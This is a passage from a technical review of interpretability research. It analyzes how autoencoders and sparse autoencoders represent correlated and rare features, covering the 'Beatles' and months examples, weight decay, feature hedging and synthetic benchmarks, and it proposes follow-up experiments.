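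They also don't include a baseline from shuffled data, which would show how much apparent structure remains when words no longer occur together in meaningful ways. Such baselines can change the interpretation of a result. For example, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues used random data to obtain results similar to a published finding about concepts in language models. Prieto and colleagues have released their code and list of categories, so most of these measurements should be fairly easy to add.

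### Repeats with other methods and data

Prieto and colleagues did check whether semantic clusters appear under other conditions, and they found them each time.

| Repeat | What changed | Restricted to words with a low R²? |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and PaCMAP | The method for drawing the directions | No, it shows the 4,000 most frequent words |
| OpenWebText | The text, now from web pages, and the block size, now 10 records | No |
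| Small transformer | The network and its task | No |

The repeat with t-SNE is only a partly independent check on the UMAP result. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) explains that the two methods are closely related, and that changing a single setting of t-SNE produces a range of plots that includes UMAP's. Agreement between them makes it less likely that the clusters are a quirk of UMAP alone, but both methods could distort the data in the same way.

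In the OpenWebText experiment, Prieto and colleagues moved the window by 10 records at a time, the length of a block, so the samples didn't overlap. The clusters therefore don't depend on the overlap in the WikiText data or on Wikipedia's style of writing.

The transformer has the same type of architecture as a language model, but at each position in a text, it had to predict which of 16,000 vocabulary words had already occurred in a window of up to 512 words. Each word had a 768-dimensional vector, so there were about 21 words per dimension. The experiment shows that semantic clusters can form in a network with attention layers, although remembering a bag of words is much closer to the autoencoder's task than to predicting the next word.

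These repeats support the general claim that networks give related words similar directions when they have to compress information about which words are present. The specific claim about poorly reconstructed words has less support because only the WikiText autoencoders tested it. Several networks of different sizes showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

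### Direct tests of the explanation

A comparison with principal components would test whether the network projects poorly reconstructed words onto shared directions. Researchers would compute the first 200 principal components of the training samples' covariance matrix and each word's loadings on them. Because the trained network may have rotated the arrangement of words, they would compare each pair's cosine similarity in W with the cosine similarity of the pair's loadings, rather than compare coordinates.

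If Prieto and colleagues are right, the poorly reconstructed words should have nearly the same similarities and vector lengths in W as their loadings predict. If the network instead gives related words separate directions close to each other, the words will probably be less similar in W than predicted, and their vectors will be longer.

Prieto and colleagues made a comparison like this only for the months of the year, which the network reconstructs well. They also trained a linear decoder on the network's hidden states and measured how closely its output matched the ReLU network's. The match improved with larger blocks of text. However, this measure pools all words, so frequent words dominate it, and it could be high even if the linear decoder failed on most rare words.

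Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough comparison for word embeddings in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Word embeddings are vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. According to their theory, these vectors reflect the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix, where the entry for each pair of words is roughly the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance. They used this theory to predict how the months, historical years and US states would be arranged, and the predictions agreed well with trained word embeddings and with the internal representations of large language models. Their matrix corrects for word frequency, but an autoencoder with plain squared error does not, so a test on BOWS would have to use the ordinary covariance matrix.

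The other direct test is to retrain the autoencoder on shuffled data. For each word separately, researchers would move its ones to randomly chosen samples, which would preserve the word's frequency but remove its tendency to appear with particular other words. The clusters by subject should then disappear, because the network has no other source of information about meaning. Any remaining match between clusters and categories would have to come from word frequency, chance or the plotting method. A stricter version would also preserve the number of words in each sample. This would keep the slight correlation between unrelated words that arises because long passages contain more words of every kind.

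The shuffle would need to include the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a 25,000-word vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings), because other seasonal words preserved the information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The season affects so many words that removing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely changes the leading eigenvectors. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

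Researchers could follow up on this result by removing only the co-occurrences among the poorly reconstructed words and keeping their co-occurrences with well-reconstructed words. If the poorly reconstructed words take their positions mainly from the more frequent words around them, as Prieto and colleagues propose, their clusters should remain after this change and disappear only when their co-occurrences with the frequent words are also removed.

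## From shared to separate directions: Beatles, Christmas, months and Roman numerals

If neighboring words help to reconstruct a word, the trained network's weights should show how much they help. Before the ReLU, the network's value for word i is the sum of the word's own signal, the interference and the offset:

‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ

Since fᵢ is either 1 or 0, the signal equals the squared length of the word's direction when the word is present and 0 when it is absent.

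### Three ways to reach the same R-squared

Suppose a word occurs in 100 of 1,000 samples. The words that usually accompany it appear in 80 of those samples and in 20 of the 900 samples without it. The table shows three networks that each reconstruct the word with an R² of about 0.60.

| | Signal | Interference from companions | Offset | Output: word with companions | Output: word alone | Output: companions alone |
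|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate direction | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shared direction | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mixture | 0.5 | 0.65 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.05 |

With a separate direction, the network detects the word everywhere, but its output is always too small. With a shared direction, it mainly detects the word's companions, so it misses the word when the companions are absent and falsely detects it when they occur without it. In the mixture, the output is large only when the word and its companions occur together, because the offset cancels nearly all of what either contributes alone.

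In a one-hot test, where every other word is absent, the output is 0.4 for the separate direction and 0 for the other two. A score near zero therefore shows that a word depends on its context, but it doesn't show that the word's own signal is weak. The offset suits ordinary samples with many active words, and it can cancel a strong signal when the word is alone.

Researchers could measure the signal itself by deleting only the word from a real sample. This lowers the value before the ReLU by exactly the squared length of the word's direction, which is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 in the three networks.

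### "Beatles", "Christmas" and "mbar"

Prieto and colleagues applied the one-hot test to words from WikiText. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. Their R² on the validation samples is above 0.5, but their one-hot R² is close to zero. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improve the reconstruction.

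The remaining 19% are probably samples in which the network misses the word. A ReLU output can't be negative, so context can hardly increase the error of an output near zero unless it raises the output to almost 2. If the network does output about zero in 19% of the word's samples, these misses alone would keep the word's R² below about 0.81.

"Christmas" is more frequent than "Beatles" and has a longer vector, so its reconstruction is positive whenever it occurs, even in an unrelated passage. On its own, the word produces an output of only 0.2, and words such as "December" and "Day" bring it closer to 1. Prieto and colleagues report that interference helps in 81% of samples, the same figure as for "Beatles".

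Interference helps "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation sample that contains it. The supporting words include "barometric" and "inHg", another unit of pressure. The samples overlap heavily, so this result may rest on only a few articles.

### How the network avoids false positives

The words that occur with a given word often occur without it too, and the resulting false positives can add a lot of squared error. If a word occurs in 1% of samples, an output of 0.1 for that word in all the other samples adds about as much squared error as missing the word every time it occurs. The network therefore needs some way to keep the output at zero when the word is absent.

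An autoencoder can arrange directions so that irrelevant interference cancels. The directions of the twelve months form a circle, with "Christmas" on the same side as "December". "December" alone raises the value for "Christmas", but when a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel, which avoids a false positive for "Christmas".

The other way is the negative offset. Prieto and colleagues compared supportive contexts with and without the target word. When "Beatles" is present, the related words push its value above zero. In similar contexts without "Beatles", the value stays low enough that the offset and the ReLU set it to zero. This pattern is closer to the mixture in the table than to the purely shared direction, because a network that only detected the related words would give nearly the same output in both cases.

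Shi and colleagues note that a negative offset has the drawback of also shrinking active signals. With an offset of −0.1, a word needs a squared length of 1.1 to produce an output of 1 by itself. A word with a shorter vector reaches 1 only if its context adds to the signal, so "Christmas" gets a smaller output in an unusual passage and "mbar" may get none.

This failure barely lowers R², because unusual contexts are rare. If 5% of a word's samples had an unusual context and the network missed the word completely in those, the word's R² would fall by only about 0.05. For "mbar", the validation samples contain no case in which context failed to help, so the one-hot test is the only evidence that the network would miss it elsewhere.

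### Twelve artificial months

Prieto and colleagues modeled their twelve artificial features on the months of the year. To make a sample, they pick a position in the year, shift it slightly at random, and then activate each month independently, with a higher probability for months near the chosen position. With their default settings, a sample centered on January contains January with probability of about 0.95, February or December with 0.91, March or November with 0.62, and July with less than 0.001.

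With these settings, we can calculate how well two arrangements would work. The first is the linear solution, which projects the months onto the leading principal components and gives a circle in two dimensions. The second places opposite months, such as January and July, at the two ends of one axis and uses a ReLU to separate them. It needs one dimension for each pair, and any months without an axis have an R² of 0.

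| Hidden dimensions | Average R², linear projection | Average R², opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

With two dimensions, the circle is clearly better. Each month has a squared length of only 1/6, so most of its reconstruction comes from interference from other months. With six dimensions, each pair of opposite months can have its own axis, and the ReLU fails only when both months in a pair are active, which happens in about 0.5% of samples.

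This comparison agrees with the results from the trained ReLU network, which switched from a circle to opposite pairs at six dimensions. With twelve dimensions, the network gave each month its own direction at right angles to the others, and the weights no longer reflected the order of the year. On data whose correlations form a figure of eight or a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks again had similar arrangements at two and three dimensions but different ones with more dimensions.

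Larger models can keep this structure. In the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues studied, the circle persists even when there are as many dimensions as words. Those embeddings scale each component by the square root of its eigenvalue's size, so the slow seasonal components remain larger than the rest, and the dot products approach the co-occurrence matrix as dimensions are added. A linear autoencoder instead weights all the components it keeps equally, so the dot products between different words approach zero.

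A similar sequence can occur while a single network trains. Elhage and colleagues followed a network that learned to compress six features, in two correlated sets of three, into three dimensions. It first learned the linear, principal-component solution, then switched to a better nonlinear one that paired features from different sets in opposite directions. This makes it plausible that, as Prieto and colleagues suggest, a network learns where words belong before it can represent them accurately, although nobody has reported this sequence for the WikiText networks.

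### Months and Roman numerals in real text

In real text, words don't all move from shared to separate directions at the same network size. Prieto and colleagues compared the months with the first ten Roman numerals in WikiText networks of increasing size. For each group, they squared the dot product of every pair of directions, added up the squares and took the square root. The result is zero when all the directions in a group are at right angles to each other.

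In small networks, both groups had an ordered arrangement that matched their correlations. As the networks grew, the months became nearly perpendicular while the Roman numerals were still in order. (One caption in the appendix states the opposite, that the months keep their structure longer, but the main text and the caption of the comparison agree that the months lose it first.)

Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference partly to frequency. The months are more common, so reconstructing them poorly adds more to the total error, and the network gives them more capacity. The two groups also differ in how their features correlate, so comparing only these two can't show which factor matters more.

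The sum of squared dot products depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their angles. In a linear network trained on the twelve artificial months, it equals m(12 − m)/12, where m is the number of hidden dimensions. The sum is low when m is very small because the vectors are short, reaches its maximum at six dimensions and returns to zero at twelve. A low value therefore indicates separate directions only if the vectors are also long.

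Even when the months are perpendicular to one another, they can overlap with other words, because there are far more words than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement when they trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features. The features within each set were almost perpendicular, so both sets used the same ten dimensions. Overlap causes less error between features that rarely occur together, so a network with enough dimensions may give related words separate directions while unrelated words overlap.

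If frequent words generally separate first, this would help explain how Prieto and colleagues found clusters among words with an R² below 0.3 at several network sizes. As the network grows, the words that get their own directions rise above 0.3. The words still below it are mostly those that depend on shared directions. Clustering across the whole vocabulary weakens, but the words below 0.3 can still form clusters.

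### Weight decay

The plots of word directions showed distinct clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Distinct clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues trained an 800-dimensional network with weight decay. They also compared networks with weight decays of 0 and 4 and found the same effect over a wider range of sizes. Here too, they give no numerical score for the clusters, and they don't report how weight decay changed the R² of individual words.

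Their explanation is based on weight decay, which penalizes the total squared length of the feature directions. This total differs greatly between the two kinds of solution. A projection onto m principal components has a total of m, while a network that gives each of d features a separate direction of about length 1 has a total of about d. With 800 dimensions and 10,000 words, the totals are 800 and about 10,000.

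However, a network could also reach a total of 800 by storing 800 words on perpendicular axes and ignoring the other 9,200, so weight decay alone does not favor shared directions. Sharing helps because the words are correlated. In the earlier two-topic example, storing the two topics and storing one word from each both give a total squared length of 2, but storing the topics recovers nearly three times as much variance.

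When features are independent, weight decay does lead networks to drop them. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained similar ReLU autoencoders with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 independent features whose frequency was inversely proportional to their rank. The lengths of the feature directions clustered near 0 and near 1, and stronger weight decay moved more of them near 0. With strong decay, a network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, and these tended to be the most frequent ones.

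Liu and colleagues also found that, among networks with the same number of dimensions, those that represented more features had lower error, so weight decay increases error in their setting. Together, the two experiments suggest that weight decay in the WikiText network will move words with close associates onto shared directions, but may eliminate rare words that correlate with little else. Comparing the vector lengths of equally rare words with strong and weak correlations could test this.

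### Longer passages

Lengthening each sample has a similar effect to shrinking the network, because longer samples strengthen the correlations between words. Suppose 2% of articles are about a certain topic, and each record in such an article has a 10% chance of containing each of the topic's typical words, independently of the others. In single records, any two of these words have a correlation of about 0.10. If each sample covers 20 records of the same article, each word occurs in 88% of the samples on the topic, and the correlation rises to 0.88. If ten such words shared one direction in a linear network, the R² of each would rise from 0.19 to 0.89.

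Longer samples also make every word more frequent, from 0.2% to 1.8% in this example. When more words are active at once, they produce more interference, which is harder for a ReLU to remove without also removing real signals.

Elhage and colleagues found that more pairs merged as features became more frequent in their network with three correlated pairs and two dimensions. When features were active in less than about 5% of inputs, the two members of each pair had separate directions. Between 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction, and at 15% to 20% two pairs did. Between 25% and 50%, all three had merged. These percentages apply only to that small network, but the trend agrees with Prieto and colleagues' finding that a linear decoder can reproduce more of the ReLU network's output when samples are longer.

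### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues name two ways features can share dimensions, linear and non-linear superposition. Both terms apply only to features that meet their strict definition of superposition, which requires that some decoder recover the feature to a required accuracy. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can reach that accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

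A new linear decoder, fitted to the hidden states of the frozen, trained ReLU network, recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months had exactly perpendicular directions. The months are therefore in linear superposition, and their overlap causes almost no loss of information.

This result doesn't show how much the months depend on one another. Trained directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so words with nearly separate directions also satisfy the definition. The circular plot doesn't show this either, because it includes only the two directions along which the months' vectors differ most. Twelve long, nearly perpendicular vectors could form a circle in that plot if a small part of each reflected the time of year. A one-hot test for each month would be more informative.

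The earlier word counts for the 800-dimensional network come from the same kind of test, with the required accuracy lowered to 0.5. By this standard, the 522 words that passed with a linear decoder are in linear superposition, and the 4,073 that needed a non-linear decoder are in non-linear superposition.

The first number doesn't require constructive interference. If words were uncorrelated, their R² scores under a linear decoder could add up to at most 800, one for each dimension. That is enough for 1,600 words to score 0.5, or to give 522 words a dimension each, with 278 dimensions left over. Some of the 522 may well benefit from their neighbors, but the count can't show how many. The threshold also matters, because Shi and colleagues' example of two opposite features, a standard case of non-linear superposition, scores exactly 0.5 with the best linear decoder.

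The second number means that the ReLU is essential for most of the words that pass, so the linear theory can't fully describe how the network reconstructs them, even if correlations determine much of their arrangement. Both mechanisms can also contribute to reconstructing the same word. For "Beatles", related words raise its value and the ReLU removes false positives.

The count of 5,405 remaining words, or 54% of the vocabulary, comes from subtraction and assumes that the test covered all 10,000 words. Prieto and colleagues don't state how many they tested. They must have tested more than the 4,000 words they had sorted into categories, because more than 4,000 passed. The full vocabulary is the most likely alternative, because they trained the network on it.

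Prieto and colleagues write the threshold for these counts as "R = 0.5", but their definitions use R². If they meant a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would be an R² of only 0.25, and the remaining words would score even lower. They also don't specify whether the 800-dimensional network they tested was trained with weight decay, and the figure they refer to shows networks of both kinds. Weight decay favors solutions that a linear decoder can read, so the split between 522 and 4,073 could be quite different in the other network.

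A better decoder may also partly recover the words below the threshold. The ReLU decoder computes each word's output separately from the hidden state. According to Shi and colleagues, a decoder that searches for the smallest set of active features consistent with the whole hidden state can in theory recover more features, if the directions are suitable and few features are active at once. These conditions may not hold here, because related words have similar directions and a sample of 20 records contains many words.

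## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic data with known features

It is hard to tell what an SAE has learned without a list of the language model's true features. For example, a latent that activates on passages about Christmas may match a Christmas feature in the language model, or it may blend several winter features.

The true features in synthetic data are known because experimenters choose the feature directions. For each sample, they activate some of the features and add up their directions. They train the SAE only on these sums, then compare its latents with the original directions.

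### Independent features

Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs favorable settings. Each had 3,200 latents for 3,200 true features, and a target of 20 active latents per sample, the same as the average number of active features. They tested four designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most latents at zero:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents in every sample.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some samples can use more than others.
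- JumpReLU gives latents a threshold that they must exceed.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that the first few latents also have to reconstruct the activations on their own.

In the first experiment, every feature was active in 0.625% of samples. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

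A sparse autoencoder can reach an explained variance of 0.67 without learning the right directions because 3,200 latents densely cover a 100-dimensional space. Even if the directions are random, subtracting a vector's component along the closest one removes roughly a tenth of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what is left, would explain more than 80% of the variance.

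The recovery rates of 7 to 9% mentioned earlier come from the second experiment, where feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100. TopK recovered more, at 43%. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the total variance, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%.

TopK's explained variance of 0.71 is low for an SAE that found the features behind most of the variance, probably because the features interfere with one another. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference is typically about half as large as an active feature's signal, so dozens of inactive features can have higher readings than a typical active one. An encoder that estimates all features in one pass will therefore often choose the wrong latents, even if the latents' directions are correct. This interference may make the test harder than reconstructing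 a real language model's activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues activated each feature independently. They list this as a limitation and argue that correlations between features would only make recovery harder. The limitation is more serious for the question of clusters, because independent features don't regularly occur together, so the features that these SAEs missed had no shared structure that could make them cluster.

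### Partly random SAEs on language models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for SAEs on real language models depend on learned features. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

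The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
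| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote descriptions of individual latents, and a second model used those descriptions to predict where each latent activates. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

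Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the restricted versions as matching fully trained SAEs. Across two language models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. The restricted version that came closest can also still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point, whereas the best match among 73,728 random directions would have only about 0.1.

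The SAE with a random decoder is better evidence because its decoder directions stay fixed during training, yet its best latents predicted concepts almost as well as those of the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues drew these directions to match the covariance of the activations, so they were weighted toward the leading principal components. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43. Some of the reconstruction therefore came from shared variation in the activations and didn't require learned feature directions.

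### One latent for two features

When features do occur together, an SAE with too few latents tends to mix them. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in the smallest possible case, with two perpendicular features and an SAE with one latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only one of the features.

Suppose the features are "holiday" and "Christmas", and every passage about Christmas is also about a holiday. Thirty percent of passages contain only "holiday", 10% contain both and 60% contain neither. (Chanin and colleagues used the same probabilities for two unnamed features.) The latent's encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, with no offset. This direction is *a* times the "holiday" direction plus *b* times the "Christmas" direction, where *a*² + *b*² = 1.

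The latent's activation is the dot product of the input with this direction, and the reconstruction is the activation times the direction. The squared error is then the squared length of the input minus the squared activation, which gives an average of

0.3 × (1 − a²) + 0.1 × (2 − (a + b)²)

A latent for "holiday" alone has a = 1 and b = 0. The error is lowest at a = 0.957 and b = 0.290.

| Passage | Share | Error, "holiday" only | Error, mixture |
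|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday, not Christmas | 30% | 0 | 0.084 |
| Holiday and Christmas | 10% | 1 | 0.445 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The mixture adds a little "Christmas" to the reconstruction of every holiday passage. This is wrong in three cases out of four, but the error is small each time. In the fourth case it removes more than half of a large error. The loss squares the errors, so many small ones add less to it than a few large ones.

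For "holiday", R² falls slightly, from 1 to 0.98, while for "Christmas" it rises from −0.11 to 0.29. The "Christmas" feature is now partially reconstructed. Its output is 0.36 in Christmas passages and 0.28 in other holiday passages, so it mostly indicates that the passage is about a holiday.

The best direction here is the leading principal component of the data, computed without subtracting the mean. With one latent that only has to be positive, the SAE solves almost the same problem as the linear autoencoder.

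Trained SAEs matched this calculation. When the second feature was active in 20% of the samples containing the first and in no others, its share of the latent was about a quarter of the first one's, close to the 0.24 that the formula gives. When the two features were independent, the latent represented only the first, and the decoder's offset accounted for the average of the second. When they occurred together less often than chance, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

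A penalty on active latents prevented the mixing only for two positively correlated features that could also occur separately. In that case, a mixed latent would sometimes activate for the second feature alone, which the penalty discourages. The penalty would not help in the "Christmas" example, because "Christmas" never occurs without "holiday".

A second latent lets the SAE separate features that are merely correlated. If one feature implies the other, however, the SAE can develop a different problem called feature absorption. The "holiday" latent stops activating in Christmas passages, and the "Christmas" latent adds both directions, so only one latent needs to be active instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found that hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption in wider ones.

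### Too few active latents

Mixing can also occur when the dictionary is large enough but the SAE is allowed too few active latents. Suppose the SAE in the example has two latents but can use only one per passage. With one latent for each true feature, it reconstructs only half of each Christmas passage, and the average error is 0.1. If the second latent instead points halfway between "holiday" and "Christmas", the SAE reconstructs every passage perfectly, using the first latent for other holidays and the second for Christmas.

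The second latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with "Christmas", so the feature would count as missed at a threshold of 0.8, even though the latent activates in exactly the passages that contain the feature. A latent can therefore detect a feature perfectly despite a low cosine similarity. Similarly, a direction with a low R² can still be useful.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with five features, of which two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE limited to two active latents on average learned all five features correctly. They then initialized another SAE at this correct solution and trained it with a limit of 1.8. The latents for the four features each picked up some of the fifth feature, but none of one another. When the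 correlations were negative, these latents picked up negative amounts of the fifth feature.

They also built a larger model with 50 correlated features, about 11 of them active at a time. When limited to five active latents, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Training therefore pushes an SAE away from the correct dictionary when the limit is too low, and researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity would reject the correct one. Too low a limit affected every latent, whereas too high a limit also caused mixing but left many latents correct.

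This probably matters for real SAEs. In layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, probing worked best with around 200 active latents. With fewer, the latents overlapped more with arbitrary inputs, as they did in the synthetic data when they mixed features. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, even for larger language models, but the right number for those models is unknown because nobody can count their true features.

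### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly, without knowing the true features. If an SAE has mixed a missing feature into its existing latents, giving that feature its own latent should remove it from the others. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the extra latents. They measured how much the old decoder directions had changed along the new ones, compared with random directions.

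On Gemma-2-2b, the effect appeared in every dictionary tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was strongest in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents and declined with size.

In one case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent activated on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. Of the existing latents, the one that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction activated on "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. So before the change, the SAE seems to have stored part of the missing feature in a latent with a closely related meaning. This is one example, and they looked at the latent that changed the most, so it doesn't show how often the affected latents are related in meaning.

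### Hedging and principal components

Hedging, like projection onto principal components, arises because a model can lower its squared error by predicting a feature from the features that usually appear with it. In both cases, correlated features come to share a direction, and the rarer ones can have a low R² because the reconstruction mostly reflects the more common ones.

The main difference is that a bottleneck autoencoder learns the directions of the features, while an SAE receives activations in which the language model has already set them. The autoencoder can move "Christmas" closer to "December" by changing a column of its matrix, but an SAE can only learn its latents. Hedging puts a bit of the missing feature into the latents of related features. A missed feature's position in an SAE is therefore a pattern of overlaps with many latents rather than a single vector that can be plotted.

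Features in an SAE may share a latent because the dictionary is too small or because sparsity allows too few latents to be active at once. In PCA, features share components only because there are too few components, since every component can contribute to every input.

An SAE usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions, so it can give features separate latents even when they are correlated. But this works only if training finds the right latents, and in Korznikov and colleagues' test, training failed to find them for three of the four designs.

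Unlike the bottleneck network, an SAE has separate weights for its encoder and decoder, so it can detect one feature and add the directions of several to the reconstruction, as in absorption. Researchers need to examine both the encoder and the decoder to find out what has happened to a missed feature.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

Some features are hard to recover even with enough latents. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes independent features that a language model has already compressed into fewer dimensions. Its SAE uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding and has no offset. The paper proves that if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE whose latents match the true directions minimizes the loss.

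The latents' values can still be wrong. In one example, the first of three features has its own dimension, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. The three features' true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the activations are 0.5 in the first dimension and 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 in the second. The SAE returns the correct value for the first feature, but 0.2 instead of 1.0 for the second and 0 instead of 0.8 for the third.

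Features can also vanish in the triangle arrangement described earlier, where true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0.

These errors are only partly due to the SAE. In the first example, true values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activations. The SAE reconstructs those activations perfectly, and no method could distinguish the two cases without further knowledge of the features.

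Cui and colleagues show that full recovery is possible when the features are extremely sparse, because then at most one is active in nearly every sample. In their examples, overlapping features point away from each other, so all the interference is harmful. Features that shrink this way lose value whenever their opposites are active, and because the features are independent, nothing in the data compensates for the loss. A low R² from this cause would not produce clusters by subject.

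### SynthSAEBench

SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a more realistic test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. The features are randomly correlated, and 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features can't have their own latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to give every feature its own latent.

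Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector for its closest true feature, using F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88 despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but were poor detectors. They choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, much like the greedy search that can reconstruct activations from random directions. Packing the features into fewer dimensions raised these SAEs' explained variance but worsened their match with the true features.

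For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained simple linear classifiers using labels for which features were active in each training sample. The classifiers achieved an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contain nearly all the information needed to detect these features, and the SAEs fail to extract some of it. The comparison leaves out the 12,288 rarest features.

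Stronger correlations slightly raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1, as expected from hedging. The cosine similarity between latents and true features showed no clear trend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that crowding and the trees, themselves an extreme form of correlation, hide the effect of the random correlations.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and again found high explained variance with poor recovery. BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with 20 active latents, but the average cosine similarity between true and learned features was only 0.32. TopK scored highest, at 0.64, and Matryoshka scored lowest, although it had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery, so the ranking of designs is less certain than the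 finding that recovery lags behind reconstruction.

### Testing whether missed features cluster

None of these experiments examines how missed features relate to one another. SynthSAEBench's main scores are averages over latents, so features without a latent have little effect on them. A brief literature search found no experiment that measures whether the features an SAE fails to recover still cluster by meaning.

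Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, because training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU. The benchmark's features are correlated at random rather than by topic, so researchers would first need to group them into topics, for example 128 topics of 128 features each. Features on the same topic would tend to occur together, and every topic would have the same mix of frequent and rare features. The feature directions would stay random so that related features don't start out close together, and any grouping by topic would have to come from the SAE.

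The next step would be to train an SAE with 4,096 latents and identify the features without a close match. Researchers would then compute the cosine similarity between each missed feature's direction and every decoder direction. If hedging occurs, a missed feature should overlap more with the latents of its own topic, and two missed features on the same topic should have similar patterns of overlap. The score could be the share of a feature's nearest neighbors, by overlap pattern, that belong to its topic, which would be just under 1% by chance.

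Comparing missed features by which latents are active when each feature is present would be a mistake. A missed feature often occurs with other features, whose latents will then be active. Missed features would therefore appear to cluster by topic even if the SAE did not represent them at all.

Chance overlap between directions can also hide a missed feature's share if that share is small. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value. In the "Christmas" example, the missed feature occurred in a quarter of holiday passages and got a share of 0.29, but one that occurs in 2% of its companion's samples would get only about 0.02. Researchers could subtract the known overlap between the missed feature and the true feature that each latent represents, then average the results over the roughly 32 latents per topic. Even then, the rarest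 features' shares may be too small to detect.

Three comparisons would help to interpret the result:

- Data with the same frequencies but no correlations should produce no clusters.
- An SAE with fixed random decoder directions should produce none either.
- Wider dictionaries should show weaker overlaps if hedging is the cause, because more features get their own latents.

Researchers should also report the scores separately for different levels of R² and feature frequency. They could get each feature's R² by fitting a linear decoder from the latents to the feature's true values and testing it on new samples.

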